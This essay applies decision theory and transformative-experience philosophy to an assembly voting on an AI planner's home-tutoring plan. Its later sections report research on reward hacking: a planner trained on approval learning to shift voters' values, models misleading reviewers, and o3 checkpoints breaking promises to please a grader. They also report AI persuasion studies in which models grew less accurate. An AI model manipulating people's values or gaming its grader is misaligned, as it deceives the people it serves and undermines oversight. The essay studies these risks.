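People have more reason to trust an average from 1,000 strangers than one from ten, but predictions hardly changed when Walsh and Ayton raised the number in another of their experiments. They also invented a disease, piciloma, so that nobody could have prior knowledge of it. When they raised the reported happiness of other patients from 3 to 7, predictions rose by 1.9 points among people who had no description of the disease, and by only 0.8 among people who had one.

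None of these people developed the disease, so Walsh and Ayton could not check each person's prediction. Somebody with unusual needs may be right to expect an experience different from the average patient's. An assembly has less reason to ignore averages, since it is deciding for 50,000 children. If it had reliable reports from children elsewhere who had grown up with tutors, it should probably give those reports more weight than its members would be inclined to.

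### Stockholm's congestion charge

A city's residents can also change their minds about a policy after living with it. In January 2006 Stockholm began a seven-month trial of charging drivers who crossed the inner-city boundary on weekdays. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth during the trial. The charge stopped at the end of July, and the city held a referendum in September.

Jonas Eliasson, a transport economist who worked on the scheme, traces public opinion in *The Stockholm Congestion Charges* (2014). About a third of residents supported the charge shortly before the trial, and about 53% of the city's voters supported it in the referendum afterward. The charge returned permanently in August 2007, and by 2011 support had reached about 70%. Several surrounding municipalities held their own votes in 2006, and most voters there opposed the charge, so even after the trial the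 result depended on which residents were asked.

An obvious explanation is that opponents who had expected the charge to do nothing learned otherwise when they saw the queues shrink. But people may also get used to a charge and stop objecting, whatever it does. After the 2006 election, a new national government kept the charge and used the money for roads, which probably won over some drivers.

By the time of the referendum, the charge had been off for seven weeks, so residents who simply preferred things as they were would have voted against bringing it back. Better information is therefore a plausible reason for much of the early rise, although seven months of paying may also have made the charge less alarming. The later rise is harder to explain this way, because residents already knew by 2006 roughly how the charge affected traffic.

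Surveys of the same people before and after a change could distinguish the effect of information from that of habituation. Suppose support for the charge rises by 20 percentage points, and 60 of every 100 residents learned that it worked better than they had thought, while the other 40 were already right. If information explains the whole rise, support should increase by about 33 points in the first group and not at all in the second. If habituation explains it, support should increase by about 20 points in both groups.

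Maria Börjesson, Eliasson and Carl Hamilton did a similar study in Gothenburg, which introduced a charge in 2013. In *Why Experience Changes Attitudes to Congestion Pricing* (2016), they report that support rose there too, but changes in beliefs about the charge's effects explained little of the rise. They concluded that the main cause was status quo bias, a preference for whatever is already in place. This shows that residents can come to approve of a policy without learning much about it, though it doesn't settle what happened in Stockholm, where the charge relieved worse congestion.

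However, status quo bias may also explain why so many people first opposed the charges. If the city adopted home tutoring and residents approved of it after getting used to it, their approval would be weaker evidence that the plan was good, but that wouldn't show that the assembly's earlier doubts were right. Whether values formed by adaptation should count at all is a separate question.

### When there is nobody to ask

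Dialysis patients could report on dialysis, and Stockholm could look at London, which had had a congestion charge since 2003, but there would be no earlier example of a city in which no child has classmates. Some philosophers argue that people cannot, even in principle, judge the value of certain experiences before having them. Where that argument doesn't apply, the assembly could still collect evidence about parts of the plan.

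A pilot scheme would give the best evidence about daily life. The assembly could refuse to consider the full plan until the planner had proposed a pilot. If more families volunteered than the pilot could take, a lottery could decide which children got tutors, so the groups would differ only by chance. Both groups could report their moods at random moments, as the dialysis patients did. With 49 pairs, Riis and colleagues had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 on their scale. Precision improves with the square root of the number of pairs, so 300 similar pairs could detect a difference of about 0.09.

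The pilot could also help to show whether parents change their minds because of the results or because they get used to tutoring. Before it began, parents could state what they expected and which results would make them oppose the plan. Researchers could then compare parents whose children had tutors with parents in another district who had only read the results. If both groups became more favourable, the results had probably persuaded them. If only the first group did, familiarity might be the reason, though those parents might also have noticed benefits that the published results missed. Researchers could ask the first group again after their children had spent a term back in classrooms.

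But children in a pilot would still live in a city full of schoolchildren. If the pilot covered 5% of children, a tutored child who knew twenty others of the same age would, on average, know nineteen who went to school. Those children would bring home jokes, games and gossip that the tutored child could share. If the whole city adopted the plan, all twenty would be at home with tutors. Each child could therefore lose much more than the pilot measured. The loss could also be smaller, because parents might set up clubs and sports teams that they wouldn't bother to organise for a few hundred children.

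Measuring the moods of 300 children in a pilot would also miss other effects that depend on scale. During a pilot, the city's teachers keep their jobs, and an unhappy child can return to a classroom. Under the full plan, teachers would find other work, the city might sell the school buildings, and employers would have to adjust to thousands of parents staying at home.

Precedents could fill some of the gaps. Many families already educate their children at home, but they choose to do so, and many arrange for the children to meet others. Whole cities closed their schools during the COVID-19 pandemic, which shows what happens when nearly every child stays at home, but the closures were sudden and temporary, and came with illness and fear. Australia's School of the Air has taught children on remote farms since the 1950s, first by radio, so some of its former pupils could describe how they got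 on as adults. But they grew up among few other children anyway, so their experience would be a poor guide to that of a child surrounded by thousands of others who were also at home. Because the precedents differ from the plan in different ways, a problem that appeared in all of them would deserve particular attention.

A simulation of the city could help the assembly estimate practical consequences, such as how many parents would have to change their working hours, and see how the estimates varied with the assumptions. An AI system could also simulate conversations with adults who had grown up under the plan. These might suggest possibilities that the members had missed, but a simulated adult's satisfaction would be another prediction, not a report from experience, and the system would have learned about people mainly from those who had classmates. If the planner ran the simulation, the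 assembly would be hearing the planner's own forecast in a more persuasive form.

Some effects of the plan would take decades to observe. Children who joined the pilot at five would turn eighteen after thirteen years, and it would take another decade or more to see how they managed at work, in marriage and as parents. Even then, most of their colleagues and partners would have gone to school. Nobody could observe a city run by adults who had all grown up without classmates until the whole city had adopted the plan and a generation had passed.

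## Can it be rational to approve an outcome one cannot imagine?

Since the members cannot observe such a city before they vote, they might try to imagine living in one. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot imagine some experiences until they have had them, and so cannot choose them rationally in the usual way.

Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) opens with a chapter called *Becoming a Vampire*, in which the reader has one chance to become a vampire. A painless bite would bring immortality, great strength and new sensations, along with a need to drink blood, which modern vampires get from cows and chickens. The reader's friends have all accepted. They say that they would never go back, but that a human cannot understand what being a vampire is like. Paul thinks relying solely on their word would be suspect, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

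Paul believes that many real decisions, such as whether to have a first child, are like this. Villiger (2024), in a review article also called *Transformative Experience*, sets out her reasoning in detail. In outline:

1. To choose rationally, a person estimates the value of every outcome an option could have, multiplies each value by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total.
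2. In many personal decisions, much of an outcome's value lies in what it would be like to live it. Paul calls this its subjective value.
3. To estimate subjective value, a person has to imagine living the outcome.
4. Nobody can imagine certain outcomes without having had an experience of that kind.
5. A person who faces such an outcome therefore cannot estimate its value, and cannot choose rationally by this method.

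The same difficulty applies to refusing, since someone who stays human doesn't know what they are missing. If Paul is right, a veto holder cannot assume that rejecting a strange outcome is the rational choice.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could learn only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes what they most care about. Trying durian, a pungent fruit, for the first time teaches people what it tastes like but rarely changes what they most care about. A person deaf from birth who gets a cochlear implant might both learn what hearing is like and come to want a different life.

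Some critics reject the fourth step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* describes Elizabeth Harman's suggestion that people can learn something about parenthood by caring for a much younger sibling. Paul replies that anyone who learned enough this way has already had the transformative experience. That reply makes the step true almost by definition, but it doesn't settle how many real decisions the step covers. The assembly's members have all spent school holidays at home, so they can imagine part of a tutored child's week. But they had classmates to go back to, and none of them has lived among adults who never had classmates.

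### Choosing in order to discover

Paul's own solution is that people should instead ask whether they want to discover who they would become, regardless of how good the new life turns out to be.

This proposal has found few supporters. Villiger reports the objection that if the unknown feel of a new life could outweigh everything else about that life, it could presumably outweigh the value of discovery too. The proposal also doesn't help someone choose between two unfamiliar lives, since either would bring a discovery. In a review of *Transformative Experience*, Bykvist (2015) writes that many people, including him, do not care about such discoveries, and he doubts that this makes them irrational.

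Choosing an outcome in order to discover what it is like suits an assembly even less. Curiosity is a good reason for an adult to try durian, because the adult is the one who tastes it. The assembly's members would be choosing for 50,000 children and would only watch the results, so curiosity is a poor reason for them to take away a child's classmates.

### Taking other people's word for it

The third step looks weaker. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, but nobody can describe it. It seems rational to look, even though people cannot imagine what they will see before looking. Bykvist similarly argues that if the value of an experience depends on how people respond to it, they need only predict whether they will like it.

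Paul mainly objects that people who rely on such evidence do not choose authentically. She gives the example of Sally, who has always believed that having a child would make her happy but decides against it because of research on parents' well-being. Paul thinks Sally gives up her autonomy for the sake of rationality. Bykvist replies that if Sally wants a child because she expects to be happy, she should use evidence about happiness. Bykvist seems right, because Sally is using the research to pursue her own aim.

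Paul's objection has little force against an assembly, even if she is right about Sally. Members who vote on other people's children are not expressing who they are, and they ought to consider how children in general respond. But nobody yet knows what the outcome they are voting on is like. Reports from a few tutored children elsewhere would help, but could be ambiguous. *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better* points out that "peacefulness" could mean rich tranquillity or apathetic numbness, and a report that tutored children were peaceful could mean either.

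### Uncertainty about one's own values

In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew treats uncertainty about how much one will value an outcome the same way as any other uncertainty. Someone who doesn't know how much they will value parenthood can assign a probability to each possibility, just as they could if they didn't know whether it would rain.

Villiger (2021), in *A rational route to transformative decisions*, illustrates this with 100 parents. Seventy rate the value of being a parent at 12, twenty at 2, and ten at −5. Someone who expects to resemble them could estimate the value as

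0.7 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.3,

and compare this with the value of staying childless. Pettigrew insists that this is not the same as obeying the majority. If the person learned that these parents had drastically different values from theirs in every other part of life, they would reasonably abandon the estimate.

A harder problem is that people have no common scale for how much they value an experience. One parent's 12 might be another's 5, just as the same temperature has different numbers in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Two fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, are enough to convert between temperature scales. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs doubts that people can always find two experiences that would let them convert between their value scales.

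Pettigrew measures values on such a scale by the gambles people would accept. Suppose the best outcome is worth 10 and the worst 0. If someone would be equally happy with a third outcome for certain or a gamble with a 75% chance of the best and a 25% chance of the worst, the third is worth 7.5. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, objects that risk can be part of what makes an experience valuable, as in mountaineering. Risk could also make an outcome worse, since parents might resent the assembly for gambling with their children even if things turned out well.

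Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that an AI system could not supply the missing numbers, even under ideal conditions, because the necessary data do not exist. A system could track how many baby videos someone watches, but it would need a rule drawn from other people to predict how much that person would value parenthood. For a city without classmates, there are no other people to draw such a rule from. Villiger concludes that AI does not make rational choice possible in such cases, which seems too strong if a rough prediction would settle the decision.

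### Ranking without exact values

A person may need to know very little about an outcome to choose it rationally, as an example in Villiger's 2021 paper shows. Ann, who has never eaten durian, is in the Indonesian countryside when her blood sugar drops. Unless she eats soon, she will have a migraine for days, and the only stall nearby sells durian. She cannot imagine the taste, but she can rationally eat the durian if even a disgusting fruit would be better than the migraine.

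This reasoning suits a veto because the assembly only has to compare the plan with the status quo. It should accept the plan if even the worst possible outcome is better than the status quo, and reject it if even the best is worse. In either case, the members don't have to know where in that range the outcome would fall.

When the status quo lies inside the range, Villiger treats every value in it as equally likely, so a range from −40 to 20 has an expected value of −10, its midpoint. Villiger also argues that bad experiences can be worse than good ones can be good, so the range for an unknown experience is skewed towards negative values. A person can therefore rationally refuse such an experience if their present life is tolerable and accept it if they are in despair.

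Villiger means this for cases in which a person knows nothing more specific. Even so, it is a weak basis for a decision. Having no evidence about the odds is a poor reason to think they are equal, and contented people who followed the rule would turn down many experiences they would have been glad to have. The limits of the range are more useful if members have good reasons for them.

### Effects nobody can yet describe

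So far, the assembly has at least known what it was trying to value. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, consider people who do not know all the possible outcomes. New parents, for example, may discover a kind of tiredness they had not known existed. Steele and Stefánsson suggest adding a "catch-all" to the list of possibilities to stand for everything the list leaves out.

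To value the catch-all, members would ask how they would judge it if they knew more but otherwise had the same beliefs and preferences. They would then average the possible answers, weighted by probability. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) has a similar formula for the value of an action:

*ξv*\* + (1 − *ξ*)*m*,

where *ξ* is the weight on unforeseeable outcomes, *v*\* is the value a person places on them, and *m* is the expected value of what they can foresee. Suppose the members value the foreseeable effects of home tutoring at 5. If they give the unforeseeable a weight of 20% and a value of −30, the plan is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 5 = −2, and they should reject it.

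Steele and Stefánsson propose basing these figures on similar past decisions, because surprises may tend to be worse in some areas than in others. The assembly could study how earlier changes to childhood, such as compulsory schooling, surprised the people who introduced them. This would give only a rough figure, but leaving out the catch-all amounts to assuming that surprises will not affect the decision.

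The method works less well for personal transformation, because growing up without classmates would change what people know and what they value at the same time. Steele and Stefánsson propose that people should defer only to future selves who are more enlightened. But somebody must first decide which changes are enlightening, and the members may disagree about that.

### An adviser who knew both lives

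Philosophers were debating a related idea well before Paul's book. Loeb (1995) quotes Peter Railton's view that a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they were "fully and vividly informed" and made no errors of reasoning. In Loeb's modest example of how information can improve desires, a philosopher who dreams of becoming a lifeguard might lose interest on learning that lifeguards earn less than philosophers. If an adviser knew both kinds of childhood as vividly as Railton requires, the assembly could ask the adviser which was better.

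Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls this approach unworkable. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's point that the limitations a full-information account removes help shape how people value things. A child with only one friend may treasure that friend partly because they have no other. An adviser who remembered hundreds of friendships might know this without being able to feel what the child feels.

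*Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) also challenges the ideal of a "birds-eye" view of all one's possible lives. David Velleman's distinction between imagining what Napoleon saw at Austerlitz and imagining being Napoleon, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, helps explain the difficulty. Imagining being Napoleon would require leaving oneself out entirely. Our adviser would have to know what it is like never to have had a classmate, while remembering classmates. If the adviser lived the two childhoods one after the other, memories of the first would colour the second, and forgetting the first would leave nothing to compare the second with.

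These objections count heavily against defining a person's good by one perfect point of view, but less against ordinary advice. People who emigrate at twenty can usefully compare two countries, even though they experience neither as a lifelong resident does. Similarly, the assembly could learn from people who had spent half their childhood with a tutor and half in a classroom.

An adviser must also be able to explain its verdict. Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that what a person's fully informed self could reasonably want them to want depends on what that self could reliably convey to them. If an adviser, human or AI, could give the assembly only a verdict, the members would be in the same position as someone whose vampire friends recommend becoming a vampire but cannot convey what it is like.

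### The two-thirds threshold

Approving an unimaginable outcome can be rational if members have some idea of how good or bad it might be, and of the odds. Suppose the effects of home tutoring that they can imagine cancel out, with higher scores and lower costs balancing the burden on parents and the loss of teachers' jobs. The effects they cannot imagine will either add 20 to the value of the status quo or subtract 40. As with any possible harm weighed against a forgone benefit, the chance of the bad result must be below 20/(20 + 40), or one third, so members should approve only if *p*, the chance of the good result, is above 2/3.

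At 60%, they should expect a loss of 4. At 75%, they should expect a gain of 5.

The threshold changes if the imaginable effects do not cancel out. If those effects are worth *k*, the condition becomes 20*p* − 40(1 − *p*) + *k* > 0, or *p* > (40 − *k*)/60. With *k* = 10, a chance of more than one half is enough. If *k* is above 40, the members can approve without knowing the odds, and if it is below −20 they can reject. Villiger (2023), in *Rational transformative decision-making*, takes seriously Paul's argument that the unknown value of an experience can always swamp the known values. In this example, whether it can depends on the range of values the experience might have.

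*Bracketing Cluelessness* notes that people usually cannot assign precise probabilities to an action's consequences without being arbitrary. If the members can say only that *p* is between 50% and 80%, the calculation does not settle the vote. They could approve the plan only if the whole range lies above two-thirds. That rule would put the burden of proof on the planner, but it would also block some good plans.

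The planner could try to resolve this by saying that *p* is 72%. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, warns that AI can make radical uncertainty look like ordinary uncertainty. A forecaster who gives a 72% chance of rain has records of many similar days. The assembly should ask which earlier cases the planner used, and where the 20 and the 40 came from. If the planner cannot answer, the figure adds little to what the members already knew.

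### When the city could change its mind

Being able to reverse the decision makes approval easier to justify. If the city could notice a bad result early and reopen its classrooms, so that it lost 10 instead of 40, the condition would be 20*p* > 10(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/3. This lower threshold applies only if the harm would appear in time, teachers and buildings would still be available, and residents would recognise the result as bad. If any of these is doubtful, the threshold should stay close to two-thirds.

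Rejection may also be reversible, since the planner could probably propose home tutoring again, whereas the vampire offer comes only once. If *p* is 75%, approving now has an expected value of 5. Suppose the assembly could instead wait until another city had tried the plan, and would then know for certain whether it was good. It would approve only in the good case, so waiting would be worth 0.75 × 20 = 15, minus the value lost by waiting. The members should therefore reject the plan for now if that loss is less than 10, even though the chance of success is above two-thirds.

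Real evidence from another city would be less conclusive and might take decades to arrive, so waiting would help less. If every city waited for another to go first, none would have that evidence.

### Choosing for other people

Paul's vampire gambles with one life, but the assembly would be gambling with many, so it matters how the gains and losses are distributed. Suppose *p* is 70%, which gives an average gain of 2 per child. This could mean a 70% chance that all 50,000 children gain and a 30% chance that they all lose, or it could mean that 35,000 children gain 20 each while 15,000 lose 40 each. The average is the same, but in the second case the assembly knows that it will harm 15,000 children to benefit the rest. Members who thought that such losses should count double would need 20*p* > 80(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above 80%.

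The children cannot agree to the gamble either. Villiger describes a debate about whether even adult patients can give informed consent to treatments that may transform them, such as therapy with psychedelic drugs. Paul also discusses deaf parents deciding whether their deaf child should have an implant. They cannot avoid choosing for the child, because deciding against the implant also shapes the child's life. Similarly, the assembly would impose classrooms on the children by rejecting tutors, though almost every adult in the city could tell the members what classrooms are like.

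### Judging by principles

The members could also judge the plan without relying on what its outcome would be like to experience. Bykvist notes that Paul accepts that someone could rationally refuse to become a vampire because it seemed immoral, or refuse to fight in a war because it was unjust. Paul sets such reasons aside to focus on choices that depend on what an experience would be like. These choices may be less common than she supposes, since Reuter and Messerli (2018) report in *Transformative decisions* that subjective value often plays only a minor role in how people decide.

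Members of the assembly could apply several tests to the plan without imagining a childhood they never had. They could reject it as unfair if only rich districts would get good tutors, insist on a right for families to leave, or refuse to let the city depend on a system whose failure could endanger children's lives.

But a plan could pass every test and still be bad. If every child in the city lost their classmates, the loss would be equal, so the assembly could not object to it as unfair. A rule against endangering lives also needs a limit, because a city that accepted no risk would have to ban school buses.

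Applying a principle to a new situation can also require imagination. Suppose the members believe children have a right to one another's company. They would have to decide whether two hours a week at a sports club was enough, which depends partly on what it is like to have no more than that. Principles may conflict too. A right to leave would protect unhappy children, but if mostly rich families used it, the others would be left with tutors. To decide which principle mattered more, members would need some idea of how bad it was to be left behind.

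The principles may not last either. A generation raised by tutors, for example, might see no reason to protect a right to classmates. Villiger points out that philosophers have given little thought to how transformative experiences affect moral values.

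## Can a proposer change the values by which it is judged?

The planner could try to change the members' principles before the vote, long before a generation had grown up with tutors. *Value shaping* means changing what the veto holder cares about, rather than what it believes about the facts. The planner has a strong reason to attempt it, because shifting the assembly's ideal toward the proposal makes the proposal look better and the status quo look worse.

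From the outside, a change of values can look just like a change of beliefs. Suppose a member uses the planner's original index, in which scores (+4), money (+3) and companionship (−8) count equally, and votes no because the total is about −0.3. If the planner then convinces the member that tutored children will see more of each other than expected, companionship might rise to −6 and the total to +0.3. That is a change of belief. But the member could also go on expecting exactly the same childhood and care slightly less about its loneliness. If the weight on companionship falls from 33% to 30%, and the other two share the rest equally, the total becomes

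0.35 × 4 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.3 × 8 = 0.05,

and the member votes yes. Anyone who saw only the votes could not tell which change had happened. To find out, they would have to ask the member what the plan's effects would be, before and after.

### Four routes

The planner could start by choosing which true facts and comparisons to present. It might publish figures on bullying in classrooms, or compare home tutoring with the city's worst school instead of its average one. This mainly changes beliefs, but it can also change the weights for a while, because people overrate whatever they are focusing on, as the students in Schkade and Kahneman's study did with the Californian weather. If the old weights return a week after the vote, the planner has won the vote without permanently changing anyone's values.

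Direct persuasion can change both beliefs and values. The planner might argue that taxpayers should not have to pay for school friendships, which is an appeal to values. The planner might also argue that adults are sentimental about these friendships, which is partly a factual claim about how much they matter to children.

Members might also ask an AI adviser what they ought to care about. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) use "AI delegation" to mean basing an important decision on an AI system's recommendation or framing with little checking, comparison or thought. They warn that people who treat the answers as neutral information may unknowingly import values that the system acquired in training. Delegation can therefore change both beliefs and values, but it can also leave both unchanged. If a member still treasures friendship but votes as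 the adviser recommends, the vote no longer expresses the member's values. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that most studies look at whether people use AI advice or would be willing to, and do not establish that delegation in this strong sense is widespread.

The slowest route is through culture. If AI tutors taught the city's children from the age of five, and AI systems wrote much of what their parents read, the voters who elected a later assembly might find the idea of a classroom odd. This would change values more than beliefs, and would be hard to trace because no single message would have caused it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add that later AI systems will learn from people whom earlier systems have already influenced, so there may be no record of uninfluenced opinion to compare against.

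There is little direct evidence about this last route. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw an AI system's answer. They changed their answer in about 33% of cases when the system's answer differed from theirs and in 0.3% when it matched. Interacting with a biased system also made people more biased. But judging the mood of a face is a perceptual task, so these results are at best an analogy for what might happen to values.

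### Shaping values without intending to

A planner could learn to shape values even if its developers did not intend it to. Suppose they reward it whenever the assembly approves a plan, and it tries three ways of presenting a plan for home tutoring. A plain description persuades 40% of members, one that corrects a common mistake about costs persuades 50%, and one that opens with stories of bullied children persuades 60% by making members care less about classmates. Training on approval favours the third version, because the reward is the same whether members learned something or came to want something else. Wen and colleagues' models learned to mislead reviewers in much the same way, when a program that only looked correct earned as much reward as a correct one.

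*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training teaches a model to seek its judge's approval. The study used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. In such a run, an automated grader scores the model's answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what the developers want.

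To separate the two, the researchers taught two copies of the model that the grader and the developers favored different things. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They taught the second copy the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

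A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the model's behavior had come to depend far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The model often stated its choice explicitly in its written reasoning.

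The experiments covered coding tasks, and the trend was stronger in some than in others. An automated grader also has no values to change. Højmark and colleagues' results make it more plausible that a planner trained on votes would try to win votes, but whether it would try to change what voters value depends partly on what its developers reward. If they score each vote separately, a slow change in the city's culture would add little to the planner's reward. If they count the plans approved over ten years, anything that made later plans easier to pass would increase it.

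### Signs of influence in ordinary conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conditions in which AI might distort people's judgement. They analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of them, including the lead author, worked at Anthropic.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate what they were looking for with a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might distort the person's beliefs by leading them to think the land is degraded scrub when it is home to endangered species. Or the person might know what the forest contains but come under unnoticed pressure to adopt the view that economic needs should override environmental protection, so that the value judgement is not their own. Finally, someone who knows the facts and wants to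 protect the forest might be short of time and have an assistant write a public comment that fails to express that view, which would distort only their action. Sharma and colleagues stress that the same things can happen in the opposite direction, to someone who would otherwise have supported the development.

An AI model rated each conversation for its potential to cause each kind of distortion. For value judgements, the potential was mild if the user occasionally asked for the assistant's opinion, moderate if the assistant became an arbiter of right and wrong, and severe if the user systematically handed moral judgement to it. The table combines Anthropic's published rates of severe potential with Sharma and colleagues' counts of conversations with signs of actual distortion. These counts also include conversations with only moderate potential.

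| What could be distorted | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

About 1 in 190 conversations had moderate or severe potential to distort value judgements. Most often, users asked for a verdict on someone in their lives or on their own behaviour, and seldom disputed the answer. In some conversations, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "manipulative" and said the user should leave. At a rate of 1 in 2,100, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have nearly 48,000 severe cases among them.

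These figures measure the potential for a user's values to change, and the study found no cases where they did change. This is only weak evidence that there were none, because the method relied on users showing in the same conversation that something had gone wrong, for example by expressing regret. Someone whose values had changed might see nothing to regret. The ratings are also rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so an error of one level can turn "moderate" into "severe".

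Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or made judgements that were not their own, though this is partly circular because regret was one of the signs. It was still above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs.

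Training an assistant on such ratings might therefore reward it for taking over people's value judgements. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that developers use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, choosing the answers that the model rated highest did not substantially change the share that were disempowering. The pressure may be weaker than the raw ratings suggest, but this preference model did not counter it.

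According to Anthropic, most of these users asked for verdicts without being pushed towards them. The assembly would also have to worry about a planner that aims for a particular verdict.

### How far an AI system can move opinions

In experiments, AI systems that set out to persuade people have changed how much they agree with political statements. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. A version of GPT-4o, the most persuasive of the unmodified models they compared, raised agreement by about 12 points relative to a control group. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

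When the researchers told models to concentrate on facts and evidence, agreement rose by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they simply told them to be as persuasive as they could. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. This suggests that the models mainly changed beliefs. But agreement with a policy depends on both beliefs and values, and the ratings do not separate them.

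Many of the new beliefs may have been false, because the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. One of these methods resembles a planner trained on votes. At each turn, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9.

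*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI systems still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters. Among people who opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the kind of human persuader.

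Much of this advantage came from how much the AI systems said, which included about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the debaters' speed and message length, the systems made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against the AI. Participants could hardly tell who was misleading them, since their suspicion that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

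Five to ten months later, the researchers contacted 2,782 of the participants again. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This looks much more like a passing change of opinion than a lasting change of values, though what remained could include a small change in values.

Changes in stated opinion may be a poor guide to how the assembly will vote, because voting is an action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who discussed a petition with a persuasive AI system were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it. But the models and strategies that changed attitudes most were not generally the ones that changed behaviour most. In one test in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus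 to Save the Children. AI systems raised donations by about 15 pence more than professional fundraisers did. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

A planner could have many conversations with the same person. *Talk2AI* (2026) notes that studies often measure only the immediate effect of a single conversation. Its participants discussed the same topic with the same AI system over four weeks, which is still short compared with the years a planner might spend advising a city.

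### Writing with an opinionated assistant

People may be less guarded when software helps them express a view than when it argues with them. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch, Mor Naaman and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants. Participants wrote about a social question with an assistant that favoured one side, and their opinions moved towards that side. Most did not notice the bias. Naaman said that writing this way does not feel like being persuaded, because people think they are expressing their own thoughts.

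*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, voting rights for felons and standardised testing in schools, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Attitudes moved by roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even among people who did not accept the suggested text, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

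Half a point is an eighth of that scale, so the shift is about as large as the 12 or 13 points an AI system achieved by arguing openly, although the scales are not strictly comparable. The researchers measured attitudes in a survey after the writing task, so the result does not show whether the shift lasted. It also does not show that values changed, since someone's view of the death penalty may depend on whether they think it deters murder.

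If assembly members drafted their speeches on home tutoring with the planner's software, the software could influence them while they were working out what they thought. They would then have to defend speeches made in their own names, which might make the new view harder to give up.

### Advice about right and wrong

Experiments with moral dilemmas come closer to testing values, because every participant has the same facts. One dilemma in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) is about someone who has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online. Participants read advice written by GPT-4o, which recommended either keeping the promise or selling online. They then marked their own judgement on a 100-point scale between the two.

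In the first study, with 189 people, the two kinds of advice produced judgements about 13 points apart across six dilemmas. Whether participants thought the advice came from ChatGPT or a philosopher made no significant difference, though they rated the philosopher as more reliable. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) similarly found that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted AI advisers less than human ones but still tended to move towards the AI's advice.

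Landes and colleagues' second study, with 490 people, gave some participants good reason to distrust the adviser. It recommended interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants when asked how to deal with lazy teammates. Its later advice on the dilemmas was just as persuasive as advice from an adviser that had been sensible throughout. In a third study, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, although absurd reasons may have made advice less persuasive.

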